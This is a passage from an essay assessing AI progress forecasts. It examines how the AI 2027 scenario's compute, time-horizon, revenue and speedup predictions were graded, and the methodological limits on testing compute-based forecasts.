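However, one important compute prediction, the size of the largest training run, may have failed. The group's best guess is that by early 2026 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If that is right, total compute kept up with the scenario but the largest run did not, and some of the apparent link error is actually input error. The group says it is extremely uncertain about this because developers reveal so little.

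Other grades depend on which comparison the group used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the group's originally published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. One of the forecasters explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the 80% score for this category was the average of the two.

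The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research got a very low grade, mostly because its starting point was too high. After AI Futures Project published the scenario, METR released a study in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools, and the group then lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its revised figures put the speedup at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year. The rate of improvement may therefore have been less disappointing than the grade suggests.

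In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. It had also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it stopped grading the compute of China's leading company because it had too little data. Some of the rise may come from the new list and not from faster progress. A milestone two years into the scenario would arrive after 2.9 years at 70% of the scenario's pace and after 2.2 years at 90%.

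The authors graded their own predictions, which could bias the grading. They published every prediction with its result, and in early 2026 they preferred the average that made the scenario look worse. But they also chose which predictions to count and used their own judgment for several of the "actual" values. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations without a stake in the outcome validate influential compute-based models by systematically comparing predictions with results, as climate modellers do.

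A scenario is also an odd thing to test as a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they knowingly gave up some plausibility for detail. Even when a forecaster's median is perfectly calibrated, events will arrive later than it half of the time. A pace below 100% is therefore a reason to move dates back, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the forecaster was overconfident.

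Forecasts of the same measure can also be wrong in opposite directions. AI 2027's central trajectory has an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026, well above the one-week horizon that METR's late-2026 results imply for 50% success. Yet those results came at least a year earlier than projected by the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. Both forecasts were made in 2025, when compute was growing quickly, so they differ mainly in their assumptions about how capability responds to compute.

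### Few models, one history and no slowdown

Pimpale and colleagues had up to 228 scores from 38 models on six benchmarks, but these scores are far from independent, because a new training method spreads through the industry and raises most of them at once. Lafond and colleagues could compare the separate histories of 51 products, whereas AI has had only one history. The climate projections also share a single history, but physics separately supports the link between greenhouse gases and warming.

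Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which is often too soon for a proper test. After that, any method that predicts a score near the maximum will look accurate. Time horizons have no maximum score, but METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so a forecast could go from too high to too low without any change in the model. It seems fairest to judge a forecaster's skill using the measure as it stood when they made the forecast, but to test the link between compute and capability we want the best data available now.

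Even a successful test may not cover what people care about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Two people can therefore agree about compute and its effect on scores but disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. The review found that forecasters had overestimated benchmark scores for 2025, but argued that, as a group, they shouldn't change their views much as a result.

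A more practical obstacle for the ex post run is that outsiders have to guess how much of a company's compute went into each closed model. An error in that guess shows up as a link error, just as the confusion over the largest training run does in the grading of AI 2027.

Finally, there has been no long slowdown in frontier compute. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon to 50% of its former rate if algorithmic progress slows along with compute, and to 74% if algorithmic progress continues at its old pace. At the old trend of one doubling every seven months, the gap between the two predictions would grow by about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. A single model's horizon has a standard error of roughly 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the gap would take almost five years to reach two standard errors. Averaging four models with independent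 errors would cut that to about two and a half years, if METR still had tasks long enough to measure their horizons.
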